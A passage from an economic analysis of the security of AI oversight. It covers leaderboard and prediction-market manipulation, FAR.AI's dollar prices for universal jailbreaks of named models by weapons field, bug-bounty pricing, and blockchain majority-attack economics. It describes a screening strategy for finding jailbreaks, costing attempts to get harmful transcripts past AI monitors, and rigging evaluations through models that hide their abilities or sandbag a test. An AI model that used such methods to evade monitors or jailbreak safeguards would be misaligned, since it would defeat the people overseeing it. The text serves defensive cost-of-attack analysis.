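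Suppose a bettor had decided that day to rig the ranking in Google's favor. Google's shares cost 6.5 cents and would pay $1 if it finished first. Buying in bulk would raise the price, so assume an average price of 15 cents, for a profit of 85 cents a share. If the attack were certain to work, the bettor would need the following positions to break even.

| Cost of attack | Shares needed | Price of the shares | Other traders' losses |
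|---|---|---|---|
| $440 | 518 | $78 | $440 |
| $99,000 | 116,500 | $17,500 | $99,000 |

Almost anyone could have placed the smaller bet. The larger one would have required other traders to risk 12% of the open interest. With a 50% chance of success, the bettor would have needed about 283,000 shares, and other traders would have had to risk $240,000, or 29% of the open interest. It would have been hard to buy that many shares without pushing the price well above 15 cents. On these assumptions, the undefended site would have deterred nobody, but the $99,000 defence would probably have deterred an ordinary bettor.

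Profit from the bets is only part of G, because a developer who placed them could also win customers with the false ranking. The same false votes could win bets on both exchanges, since for December 2026 Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon.

The exchanges could make some attacks harder by changing their settlement rules. In the Bitcoin contracts that Dai and colleagues studied, manipulation disappeared once Polymarket settled them on a 60-second average instead of a single price. Averaging would work differently on Arena, because false votes stay in the score until someone removes them. If contracts settled on the average ranking over two weeks, an attacker would have to vote earlier, and Arena would have more time to find and delete the votes.

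### The price of getting past a model's safeguards

The Arena figures come from a formula. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, instead attacked real products to estimate the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak" (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). This is a way of prompting a model that gets it to comply with dangerous requests across a whole field. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five fields.

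They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that an expert had put together. To turn the random results into a price, they imagined a thrifty attacker who takes the combinations in random order. The attacker tries each on eight requests, discards it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. The search ends with the first combination to pass. If an attempt cost 2 cents, the average combination took 15 attempts and one combination in 200 passed, the expected cost would be $0.02 × 15 × 200 = $60. (These inputs are made up. The actual calculation also adjusts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten different tricks.)

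| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

For an attacker who would accept success in any field, the price was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The entries above $14,200 mean that no combination passed. If a universal jailbreak exists among combinations of this kind, the group is 95% confident that finding one would cost at least that much. The bound depends on the amount of testing as well as the strength of the safeguards, so the identical entries for Claude and GPT don't show that the two are equally secure.

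The cost of the cheapest attack is the minimum across companies as well as channels. A criminal who wants help with chemical weapons and doesn't care which model provides it would pay $102, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their safeguards. In biology, where all four models withstood the attacks, the cost is more than $14,200.

These prices are better for comparing models than for budgeting. They cover the fees for using the models but not wages or the cost of building the testing tools, and the group warns against treating them as absolute prices for attackers who lack those tools. The prices also depend heavily on the search strategy. Without the eight-request screening, the typical cost for Gemini rises from $393 to about $3,300, although the ranking of the models stays the same.

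The attacker's skill matters even more. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini the figures were about 2% and 46%. An expert would therefore spend very little on model fees, and most of the cost would be their time. The group also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more to run but can succeed where fixed prompts fail. The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound for one channel, and another channel could be cheaper.

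All these prices are for attacks on products, but a developer could use the same procedure on an AI monitor. The developer would try many ways of getting a harmful transcript past the monitor, record what each attempt costs, and calculate the expected spending up to the first reliable success. The result would be a price for one route into the monitoring pipeline, which the developer could compare with the price of a bribe or a stolen login.

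### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

AI is making software flaws cheaper to find, which lowers C for any pipeline that runs on software. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* dates the change to the end of 2025. The company, which audits cryptographic code, says an attack that once took weeks of specialist work may now take days. It cites PeckShield, another security firm, which counted 16 cryptocurrency hacks in January 2026, about 40 a month in the second quarter, and a record 50 in August.

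Losses in August came to $136 million, or about $2.7 million a hack. CoinGecko, a cryptocurrency data company, counted 245 incidents and $3.63 billion in losses from January 2025 to July 2026, an average of nearly $15 million. The comparison is rough because the two companies may count differently, but a fall in C should produce a smaller average loss like August's. If the cost of an attack falls from $100,000 to $10,000, for example, a target worth $50,000 becomes worth attacking.

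This evidence is indirect, because the number of hacks could also rise if there are more targets or more criminals. zkSecurity also sells the continuous auditing it recommends, and it does not estimate the dollar cost of finding a flaw.

The Arena estimate shows more directly how AI prices affect C. Almost all of the $2.20 per action is fees for querying AI models, at the team's assumed prices of $5.00 and $1.80 per million tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text). If those prices fell by 90%, the $99,000 attack would cost about $9,900, with no change in Arena's defences.

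How long an estimate of C remains useful depends on the safety margin and on how fast the cost is falling. If C halves every h months and nothing else changes, the attack becomes profitable after

h × log₂(C ÷ (s·G)) months,

leaving out any penalty. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and brings in $25,000 on average, a fourfold margin. If C halves every six months, the margin is gone in a year. If G is also doubling every year, because more people rely on the result, it is gone in eight months. Nobody has measured h for an oversight pipeline, so a defender should try several values and plan for a short one.

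zkSecurity considers a three-year-old audit almost worthless in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed, and expects live systems to need repeat audits every few months. A fixed interval can still miss a sudden change. The FAR.AI group tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 two weeks apart. The newer version blocked all ten of the biological jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had produced against the older one, but was about as vulnerable or more so in the other four fields. The group plans to update its leaderboard with every major model release. By late November Google's newest models were from the Gemini 4 family, so the $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro was already out of date as a guide to the company's latest safeguards.

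A defender should follow the same schedule, because each new model can also make attackers more capable. The $10,000 cheating test that Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed, for example, shows only what the AI agent it used could do for that money. Between releases, the defender should re-estimate C whenever the pipeline changes, someone publishes a new attack tool, or people are about to use the result to decide something much more valuable than before.

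## Setting bug bounties and reading security from their prices

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws. The company publishes which systems people may attack and the rewards it will pay. A researcher who finds a flaw sends a description and a demonstration. If staff confirm that the demonstration works, the company pays the reward and repairs the flaw.

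Companies run bounties mainly to get flaws fixed, but a bounty can also help a defender estimate C, because it invites strangers to look for a cheaper attack and pays them only if they find one.

### What an unclaimed reward reveals

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. Rewards can provide both upper and lower bounds on this cost. If a company pays $20,000 for a working attack, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $20,000 and probably less.

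To establish the lower limit, the company offers a reward for every new flaw, fixes each one reported, and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have a reason to do so. The lack of new reports is therefore evidence that finding the next flaw would cost more than the reward. Schechter's example is RSA, an encryption company that offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys used in its system.

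An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence than a sale. It means little unless enough skilled people are searching, know what the company will pay for, and trust it to pay. Even then, they will discount the reward for the chance that they won't receive it. Suppose a researcher expects to find a flaw that carries a $100,000 reward, but thinks there is a 50% chance that someone else will report it first and a 20% chance that the company will wrongly reject the report. The search is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $40,000, so the researcher won't start if it would cost $50,000. The unclaimed $100,000 reward would then support a lower limit of only about $40,000 on the cost of finding a flaw.

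Schechter also considered a finder who sells a flaw elsewhere for less than the reward. If the price is $20,000 and the company pays $50,000, a middleman can buy the flaw, report it and keep the $30,000 difference. He noted that this requires the company to accept anonymous reports. OpenAI (2026) runs a bounty for biological jailbreaks. It asks applicants for their name and affiliation and requires those it accepts to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a middleman would have trouble collecting the reward.

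Attackers may also be able to reuse an exploit. A system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, but not if the thief can repeat the attack ten times at no extra cost. Similarly, a trick that fools an evaluation may work on every model the evaluator tests, so the defender should compare the reward with the total gain from all those uses.

Anthropic's published results show how much an unclaimed bounty reveals about a system's security. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. It reported in February 2025 that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding one. A single $15,000 prize would have come to about $5 an hour, so the hours are better evidence of difficulty than the price. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests. When Anthropic put a less restrictive version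 online for a week, four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Both the system and the group of attackers had changed, and the failure to break the prototype did not predict how the new version would hold up.

A bounty also tests only the channels it covers. The rules of Anthropic's security bounty, as of May 2026, exclude physical intrusion, phishing, account takeovers and compromises involving an insider. There are good reasons not to invite strangers to trick employees, but in the earlier three-channel example, a bounty with these rules would have tested the $80,000 server break-in and not the $5,000 stolen login or the $30,000 bribe.

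### How to set the price

Most companies use a fixed table of rewards, with larger rewards for more serious flaws. Researchers know roughly what they will earn, and the company can plan its spending. But the company may pay far more than a flaw cost to find. If researchers can find ten flaws for $5,000 each and the reward is $50,000 per flaw, the company pays $500,000 for $50,000 of work.

Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. Suppose one researcher can find a flaw for $20,000 and the next-best researcher would need $35,000. The first has no reason to report it until the reward reaches $20,000, and might wait for more, but after $35,000 the second could claim the reward. The company pays between the two amounts and learns roughly what the flaw cost to find. Ozment (2004) analysed this scheme as an auction and used auction theory to improve it, though he also found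 fundamental problems with the concept. In a live oversight pipeline, a criminal can use the flaw while researchers wait for a better price, so a rising reward is safer before anyone relies on the system.

A third approach is to match what criminals and brokers pay. NSS Labs' *International Vulnerability Purchase Program* proposed buying every newly discovered flaw at or above black-market prices, and argued that the cost was justified because losses from cybercrime are much larger. But other buyers can raise their offers too. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which summarises research with economists and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard, reports that price alone doesn't control the market. It found that paying for better flaw-finding tools is a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stockpiles. An attacker loses a stockpiled flaw when a defender finds and fixes it.

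The last approach is to pay a share of the value at risk. Immunefi, which hosts bounties for cryptocurrency projects, awards a badge to projects that meet its standards. To qualify, a project that scales its top rewards with the funds at risk must pay at least 10% of those funds, up to a published maximum. It must also set a minimum reward of $50,000 or 25% of the maximum, whichever is lower, so that researchers report flaws promptly.

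One programme on Immunefi pays 10% of the funds affected, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $1 million. Its formula gives these rewards:

| Funds at risk | 10% of funds | Reward | Share of funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| $2 million | $200,000 | $200,000 | 10% |
| $10 million | $1 million | $1 million | 10% |
| $50 million | $5 million | $1 million | 2% |

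Capping a bug bounty makes reporting least attractive where there is most to steal. Rekt's *Cutting Corners* gives the example of Cork Protocol, a cryptocurrency project that capped its bounty at $100,000, less than 1% of the $12 million it lost in a hack.

A share of the value at risk is harder to calculate for AI oversight, because G must be estimated rather than read from a public ledger. In the earlier release example, a false pass was worth $15 million, so a 10% bounty would be $1.5 million, five times the evaluator's fee for the whole job. The evaluator could hardly offer that alone, but the insurers and agencies that rely on its results could contribute.

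### When a finder would rather steal

A legal reward can be much smaller than the criminal payoff because theft can fail, costs money and may lead to prison. Someone who has already found a flaw does better to report it if

B > s·G − C − D·F,

where B is the bounty and C is now only the cost of carrying out the theft.

A hypothetical flaw would let a thief take $2 million. The theft has a 50% chance of working, since the owner may notice and freeze the funds. Carrying it out and laundering the money costs $100,000. Prosecution would cost the thief the equivalent of $3 million in prison time, legal fees and lost earnings. As before, we assume that a thief who is caught keeps the money. The theft is worth 0.5 × $2 million − $100,000 = $900,000 before counting the risk of prosecution.

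| Chance of prosecution | Expected value of theft | Bounty needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $900,000 | 45% of the $2 million |
| 10% | $600,000 | 30% |
| 20% | $300,000 | 15% |
| 30% | $0 | Any reward is better |

A 10% bounty pays $200,000, which is enough if the chance of prosecution is above about 23%. If the finder sees only a 50% chance that the company will pay, the bounty is worth $100,000 and the threshold rises to about 27%.

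A 10% bounty works less well for large sums, because the prison sentence doesn't grow with the gain. With $20 million at stake, ten times as much as before, and the other figures unchanged, the theft is worth $6.9 million even if prosecution is certain, while the bounty pays $2 million.

Many researchers would never steal, and a reward that covers their time is enough for them. They can find and report flaws that a thief would otherwise have used, so a bounty can be useful even if other buyers would pay more. But a modest reward won't persuade a finder who has a rich buyer and little fear of the law, such as one working for a foreign government. It may also fail to persuade someone who can sell a flaw in a test to a developer. Tuning a model to exploit that flaw might break the evaluator's rules without breaking any law, leaving D·F close to zero.

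### What AI developers pay

OpenAI raised its top reward for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025). Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported a further increase in November 2026. Before bonuses, critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT now earn up to $30,000, and exceptional ones still earn up to $100,000. Bonuses can raise the total for an exceptional flaw to $172,000.

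Rewards for safety problems are lower. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The bounty also covers ways to evade account bans and controls on automation. The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI handles some of them through private programmes.

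In one of those programmes, OpenAI first offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt worked on five biological questions. In July OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000.

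By Schechter's reasoning, the increase might mean that nobody could find a universal jailbreak for $25,000. But non-disclosure agreements cover all the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone claimed the reward. OpenAI may have raised it just to attract more applicants. In the April terms, OpenAI also promised the full reward only to the first winner, so anyone who found a second jailbreak had much less reason to report it.

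Anthropic raised its reward for a universal jailbreak to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The programme was invitation-only and concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Anthropic began accepting reports of jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, but its announcement gave no prices. Google started a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with a top reward of $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. It covers attacks that make an AI product take harmful actions or leak private data, and excludes jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text.

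| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, November 2026 | Flaws in software and services | $100,000 ($172,000 with bonuses) |
| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked secrets, evaded account controls | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 |
| Anthropic safeguards, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 |
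| Google AI, October 2025 | Harmful actions and data theft through AI products | $20,000 ($30,000 with bonuses) |

None of these programmes lists a false evaluation result, a suppressed monitoring alert or a corrupted training reward among the things it pays for, though a break-in to the servers behind an evaluation would probably qualify as an ordinary security flaw.

Phone flaws are worth far more than OpenAI's $100,000 reward. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses, for attacks as sophisticated as those of commercial spyware. Crowdfense, a broker that buys flaws for government customers, advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone attacks in 2024. Apple's reward before bonuses is 20 times OpenAI's, and Crowdfense's price is 50 to 70 times OpenAI's.

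These ratios don't measure relative security, because the buyers want different things. *What Is a Bug Worth?* explains that governments pay the highest prices but demand exclusive use and expect the seller to keep the attack working. A company that buys a flaw to fix it doesn't need that upkeep, and neither does someone who wants to rig one evaluation on a known date. Even if a broker wanted to buy attacks on AI evaluations, its phone prices would be a poor guide to what it would pay for them.

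### Too many reports

AI has made it easy to write bug reports as well as to find flaws. zkSecurity says that bounty programmes are filling up with duplicates and worthless machine-written reports alongside the valuable ones, and that closing programmes for this reason is becoming the norm. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written reports.

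Checking reports can cost more than the rewards. If a programme receives 1,000 reports, 20 of them valid, and each takes $100 of staff time to check, it spends $5,000 on checking for every valid flaw. If it receives 10,000 reports and still only 20 are valid, it spends $50,000 for each. Closing the programme saves that money but, as zkSecurity points out, also closes a route for reporting flaws that every other defence missed.

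Anthropic requires reports to include a working demonstration and may reject theoretical ones written by AI. zkSecurity suggests faster automated sorting and perhaps some cost for submitting junk. A small fee, refunded if the report is valid, would deter careless researchers much more than careful ones. Suppose the reward is $10,000 and the fee is $50. A machine-written report with a 0.2% chance of being valid earns $20 on average without the fee and loses about $30 with it. A researcher who is 80% sure of a flaw can still expect to earn nearly $8,000. The fee could put off some newcomers, though, so a programme might waive it for their first few reports.

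Valid duplicates reduce what a bounty is worth to each person searching. If five people use similar AI models to find the same flaw, Anthropic rewards only the first complete report. Someone who expects four equally fast rivals should therefore value a $100,000 reward at $20,000. A company may have to raise its rewards just to maintain the same incentive to search, so a higher published price doesn't necessarily mean that its systems have become harder to break.

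### Flaws bought but not fixed

Schechter's lower limit depends on the company fixing the bugs it buys. In May 2026 Anthropic said in its rules that it was working on a broad fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. The prompt lets a user approve commands before the agent runs them, so it is a form of oversight. Anthropic still welcomed reports of new ways around it but expected to close many as duplicates. Until the fix is finished, a lack of new reports would be poor evidence that the prompt is hard to bypass, because researchers have little reason to look.

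Immunefi's standard deals with part of this problem. A project must disclose the flaws it already knows about, either publicly or by filing its own report on the platform, or else pay the full reward to anyone who reports one. This protects researchers from a company that claims it already knew about a flaw, but it doesn't require the company to fix the flaw. THORChain, a cryptocurrency network, lost $10.8 million in May 2026 to a known flaw in the signature scheme that protected its vaults, according to zkSecurity.

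Repairs also take coordination when many companies use the flawed software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan from OpenAI for handling flaws found by AI, based on experience with the programming language PHP. Under the plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This decision matters because anyone who knows about an unrepaired flaw could leak or exploit it.

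AI safeguards can be harder to repair than ordinary software. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A company that blocked every reported jailbreak until the reports stopped might end up with a model few people wanted to use.

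### Disputes over what counts as a flaw

People also disagreed about how much the jailbreak in the Amazon report mattered. The US government responded to the report by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same software flaws. It concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

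Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) was more critical of the safeguards, reporting that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Kovacs reports that Anthropic responded to one researcher's claimed jailbreak by saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

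If a bounty had covered these cases, the finders could not have known in advance whether they would be paid. The company would also have judged claims against its own product, with its money and reputation at stake.

Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks to make severity judgments more consistent. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain. The total places the jailbreak in one of five bands, from 0 to 4, but a zero on the first score puts it in the lowest band regardless of the others. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else was able to would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero,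 because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. A bounty based on this scale could therefore pay less for the same jailbreak each year, even if the model never changed.

The scale is also little use for flaws in evaluations, because a trick that turns a fail into a pass may be worth millions to a developer but give a cyberattacker no new capability. An evaluator could instead pay for a demonstrated change in the verdict. Suppose a model fails a safety test because it completes 70% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the limit is 30%. A claimant would have to get the same model below 30% without removing its ability to do the tasks. The evaluator would repeat the attempt ten times with fresh tasks and pay if it worked at least five times, a threshold borrowed from OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents.

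This would settle claims about stolen answer keys or models that hide their abilities, but not complaints that a test measures the wrong thing. It also wouldn't settle a case like Meta's chat-tuned Llama 4, where rerunning Arena's votes would not have exposed a fault and someone would have to judge whether the submission was misleading. Schechter proposed that a trusted third party confirm that a company had bought a working attack on a competitor's system at the price it claimed. An evaluation bounty could let a similar third party decide disputed claims, with the reward money set aside in advance so that the evaluator couldn't refuse to pay.

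## Paying for continuous protection against a one-off prize

Fixing a flaw or fitting a better lock can raise C for months, but a blockchain is protected only while it keeps paying honest participants. Any part of AI oversight that works the same way as a blockchain needs a much larger security budget than you would estimate by comparing C with G once.

A blockchain is a public ledger maintained by many computers, with no owner deciding who may take part. On Bitcoin, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle. About every ten minutes, one solves it, adds a "block" of transactions to the ledger and collects a reward. If two versions of the ledger conflict, miners following the rules accept the one with more computing work behind it.

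This rule makes a majority attack possible. Someone with more computing power than all the honest miners together can pay for goods in bitcoins, wait for the seller to deliver them, and then publish a longer version of the ledger in which the payment never happened. The attacker keeps both the goods and the coins, which is why people call this "double spending". (The attacker still can't take other people's coins, because that would require their private keys.)

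### Budish's three equations

Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, worked out what it costs to make such an attack unprofitable. He made the argument in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018) and expanded it in *Trust at Scale* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025).

He begins with the honest miners. Suppose they compete for a reward of R per block, and each unit of computing power costs c per block to run. Anyone can join, so miners add computing power for as long as it pays. If R is $1,000 and c is $10, 80 units would earn $12.50 each on average and more miners would join. With 125 units, each would earn $8 and some miners would leave. The total settles at N = 100 units, where

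N·c = R. (1)

Competition therefore makes honest miners spend as much as they receive.

An attacker has to outdo them for a while. Let A be the attacker's computing power as a multiple of the honest miners', and t the length of the attack, measured in blocks. The attack costs A·t·N·c and is unprofitable if

A·t·N·c > G. (2)

This is the same inequality as before, C + D·F > s·G, with certain success and no penalty. Since N·c equals R, the two equations combine into

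R > G/(A·t). (3)

If G grows a thousandfold, R must too. The miners also receive R every ten minutes, whereas the attacker collects G only once. In Budish's analogy, the fees Visa collects every ten minutes would have to rival what a thief could gain from one attack on its network.

The 2024 manuscript of *Trust at Scale* gives an example in which the attacker spends coins for an hour and sellers wait an hour before delivering. The cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest miners' power, lasts about 14 blocks and costs as much as 20 blocks of honest mining. A bare 51% majority would cost about three times as much because it would need more than nine hours to get ahead. To deter the cheapest attack, miners must receive at least a twentieth of G per block. Bitcoin adds 144 blocks a day, so deterrence costs 7.2 times G a day, or about 2,600 times G a year. Deterring a $1 billion attack would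 cost $2.6 trillion a year, and deterring a $40 billion attack would cost as much as the whole world produced in 2023.

Slower settlement makes protection cheaper. If the spending and waiting took a week instead of two hours, deterring the $1 billion attack would cost about $48 billion a year.

However, these figures leave out a subsidy to the attacker, who collects the rewards for every block in the replacement ledger. Budish shows that these rewards repay the entire cost of the attack if the attacker mines as efficiently as everyone else, the puzzles get no harder, and the coin keeps its price. He considers this case unrealistic, but even a partial refund means R has to be higher than equation 3 implies.

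### The same arithmetic for a leaderboard

Suppose a leaderboard ranks AI models by the previous day's votes. The operator pays anonymous raters to vote, and anyone can join. A false first place would earn one developer $10 million. To get it, the developer has to hire slightly more raters than the operator does, for one day. Nobody can trace the false votes, so there is no penalty.

If the operator spends $1 million a day on honest raters, the attack costs about $1 million and makes a profit of $9 million. To remove the profit, the operator has to spend about $10 million a day. The attacker can choose any day, so the operator has to spend that much every day, or $3.65 billion a year. If the prize doubles, the required spending doubles too.

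Changing the rules would be far cheaper. If the ranking used the last 30 days of votes, the attacker would have to outvote 30 days' worth of honest raters, and the operator could spend $333,000 a day, but the ranking would take longer to reflect real changes. Alternatively, if the ranking affected anyone's money on only four known days a year, the operator could limit the heavy spending to those days, at a cost of $40 million a year.

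The example understates what the defence must spend because it assumes that an attacker must outnumber the honest raters. In a close race, far fewer votes may be enough, as in the simulated attack on Arena. If the developer in the example needed only a tenth as many votes as the honest raters cast, the operator would have to spend $100 million a day.

### Equipment that an attack would ruin

Protection is so expensive in these cases because the attacker pays only for a few hours or a day of work. An attacker who also stood to lose something valuable would be much easier to deter.

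Bitcoin miners use chips that are useless for almost anything else. Budish puts miners' pay at about $250,000 a block in recent years, so an attack requiring 20 blocks' worth of mining would cost only $5 million if the attacker could rent the chips. But he estimates that all the chips are worth about $12.5 billion. If an outsider had to buy that many and the attack made them worthless, the attack would cost about 2,500 times as much. This may explain why nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin by July 2024.

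The chips lose their value only if Bitcoin does, which also hurts every honest owner of coins or chips. A crash can even attract attackers, because they can bet on it. Open bets on Bitcoin's future price came to about $24 billion on the major cryptocurrency exchanges in April 2024.

Bitcoin's users could instead respond to an attack by changing the puzzle so that the attacker's chips no longer worked, but the honest miners' chips would stop working too. Miners would then use ordinary computers, which an attacker could rent, so a second attack would be much cheaper.

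### Deposits that only the guilty lose

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced mining with deposits in September 2022. Participants deposit some of the currency as a stake, and their votes on each block count in proportion to it. A block becomes final when holders of two-thirds of the total stake have signed it. If two conflicting blocks become final, the groups that signed them must overlap by at least a third of the stake (2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3). Everyone in the overlap has signed contradictory statements, and the system can confiscate their deposits without taking anyone else's.

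*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) proves when this kind of targeted punishment is possible. That depends on whether honest participants are always active and whether messages between them always arrive within a known time.

| Honest participants | Message delays | Share of resources at which an attacker can escape targeted punishment |
|---|---|---|
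| May come and go | Limited | One-half |
| Always active | Unlimited | One-third |
| Always active | Limited | Two-thirds |

In the first two cases, an attacker large enough to rewrite the ledger is also large enough to escape punishment, whatever the design. Suppose honest participants may come and go, and two equal groups stop hearing from each other. Each has to carry on alone, because the other might have gone offline. If one group was only pretending to be cut off, it can later publish its own conflicting ledger. A newcomer sees two ledgers with equal support and can't tell which group was honest, so any rule that punished the attackers could just as easily punish their victims.

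When messages can take any length of time, an attacker with a third of the stake can send conflicting messages to two honest groups that haven't yet heard from each other. By the time the groups discover the conflict, the attacker may have sold the stake.

If honest participants are always active and delays have a known limit, the system can hold deposits longer than that limit, so the evidence arrives before the attacker can withdraw. Budish and colleagues construct a system that does this against any attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake. An attacker with more than that can control the votes that would impose the punishment.

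These conditions also matter outside blockchains. For example, a bond posted by an AI evaluator is of little use if the evaluator can withdraw it before anyone discovers a false result, or can itself decide whether it forfeits the bond.

Deposits do less to prevent stalling. Anyone with more than a third of Ethereum's stake can stop blocks from becoming final by staying silent. Because silence might just be a computer failure, Ethereum penalises it slowly. Budish calculates that halting the network for a day would cost the attacker only 0.09% of the honest stake, and halting it for a week 4.68%. An AI evaluator who delays reporting a bad result is also harder to punish than one who signs a false one, because there may be an innocent reason for the delay.

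### Police instead of more guards

A bank hires a few guards rather than enough to defeat every possible gang, because robbers also face the police and prison. Budish argues that this is why ordinary trust is so much cheaper than the trust a blockchain provides. The same police can protect thousands of banks as long as robbers don't attack them all at once, and a court can deter crimes that it never has to try.

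The United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, prisons and courts, roughly a ninth of what it would cost to protect one blockchain against a $1 billion attack in the two-hour case. Budish estimates that trust in American finance costs no more than 0.1% of the value of transactions, counting all of that $300 billion.

The leaderboard operator could save money in the same way. Suppose that investigators costing $2 million a year have a 50% chance of identifying an attacker, and a court would then impose a $25 million penalty. The expected penalty is $12.5 million, more than the $10 million prize, so the attack loses money even if false votes are free. The operator would spend $2 million a year instead of $3.65 billion, and other leaderboards could share the investigators.

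But the law has to be able to identify the attacker and reach them. A $25 million fine deters a culprit with $1 million to lose no more than a $1 million fine would, and a culprit in an uncooperative country may not fear any fine. An industry source quoted by Forkast described the market for rented computing power as "totally anonymous". Blockchains were originally meant to work without courts, so one that relies on courts to catch attackers gives up much of its purpose. AI developers have no such objection to using the law.

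### What happened to smaller coins

Majority attacks have happened in practice. About two weeks after Budish first made his draft public on 3 May 2018, an attacker double-spent around $18 million on Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of Bitcoin. Small coins are easier targets because their miners earn less, and often because general-purpose equipment can mine them.

On 31 July 2020 a single miner attacked Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic 51% Chain Attack July 31, 2020* reports that the miner secretly produced more than 3,500 blocks and then published them, replacing 12 hours of the ledger. The miner double-spent $5.6 million, according to Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*. Renting the computing power cost about 17.5 bitcoins, or less than $200,000. That estimate comes from a price chart and assumes that the miner rented all the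 computing power on offer in one market, but the attack would have been very profitable even if the true cost were ten times higher.

The miner also earned about 13,000 coins in block rewards, the subsidy that Budish's model predicts. At the price implied by the double-spending total, the coins were worth about $90,000, or roughly half the rental bill.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives an even more lopsided example from Bitcoin Gold, where attackers spent about $1,200 on rented computing power to double-spend about $72,000.

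These attacks provide little support for the idea that attackers lose money because the coin's price falls. Budish lists two more attacks on Ethereum Classic in August 2020. The coin's market value was $860 million the day before the first attack and $760 million the day before the third, a fall of only 12%. Other market movements could have hidden a larger effect, but Budish and colleagues also describe the general evidence for price crashes after double-spending as weak.

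Victims may be able to fight back. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) shows that a victim who can also rent a majority of the computing power could restore the original ledger, and that this threat can deter an attack. Lovejoy, in *An Empirical Analysis of Chain Reorganizations and Double Spend Attacks*, concludes from attacks he detected that counterattacking may be a workable defence. Budish accepts the logic but objects that every large user would have to be ready to launch a majority attack at any time.

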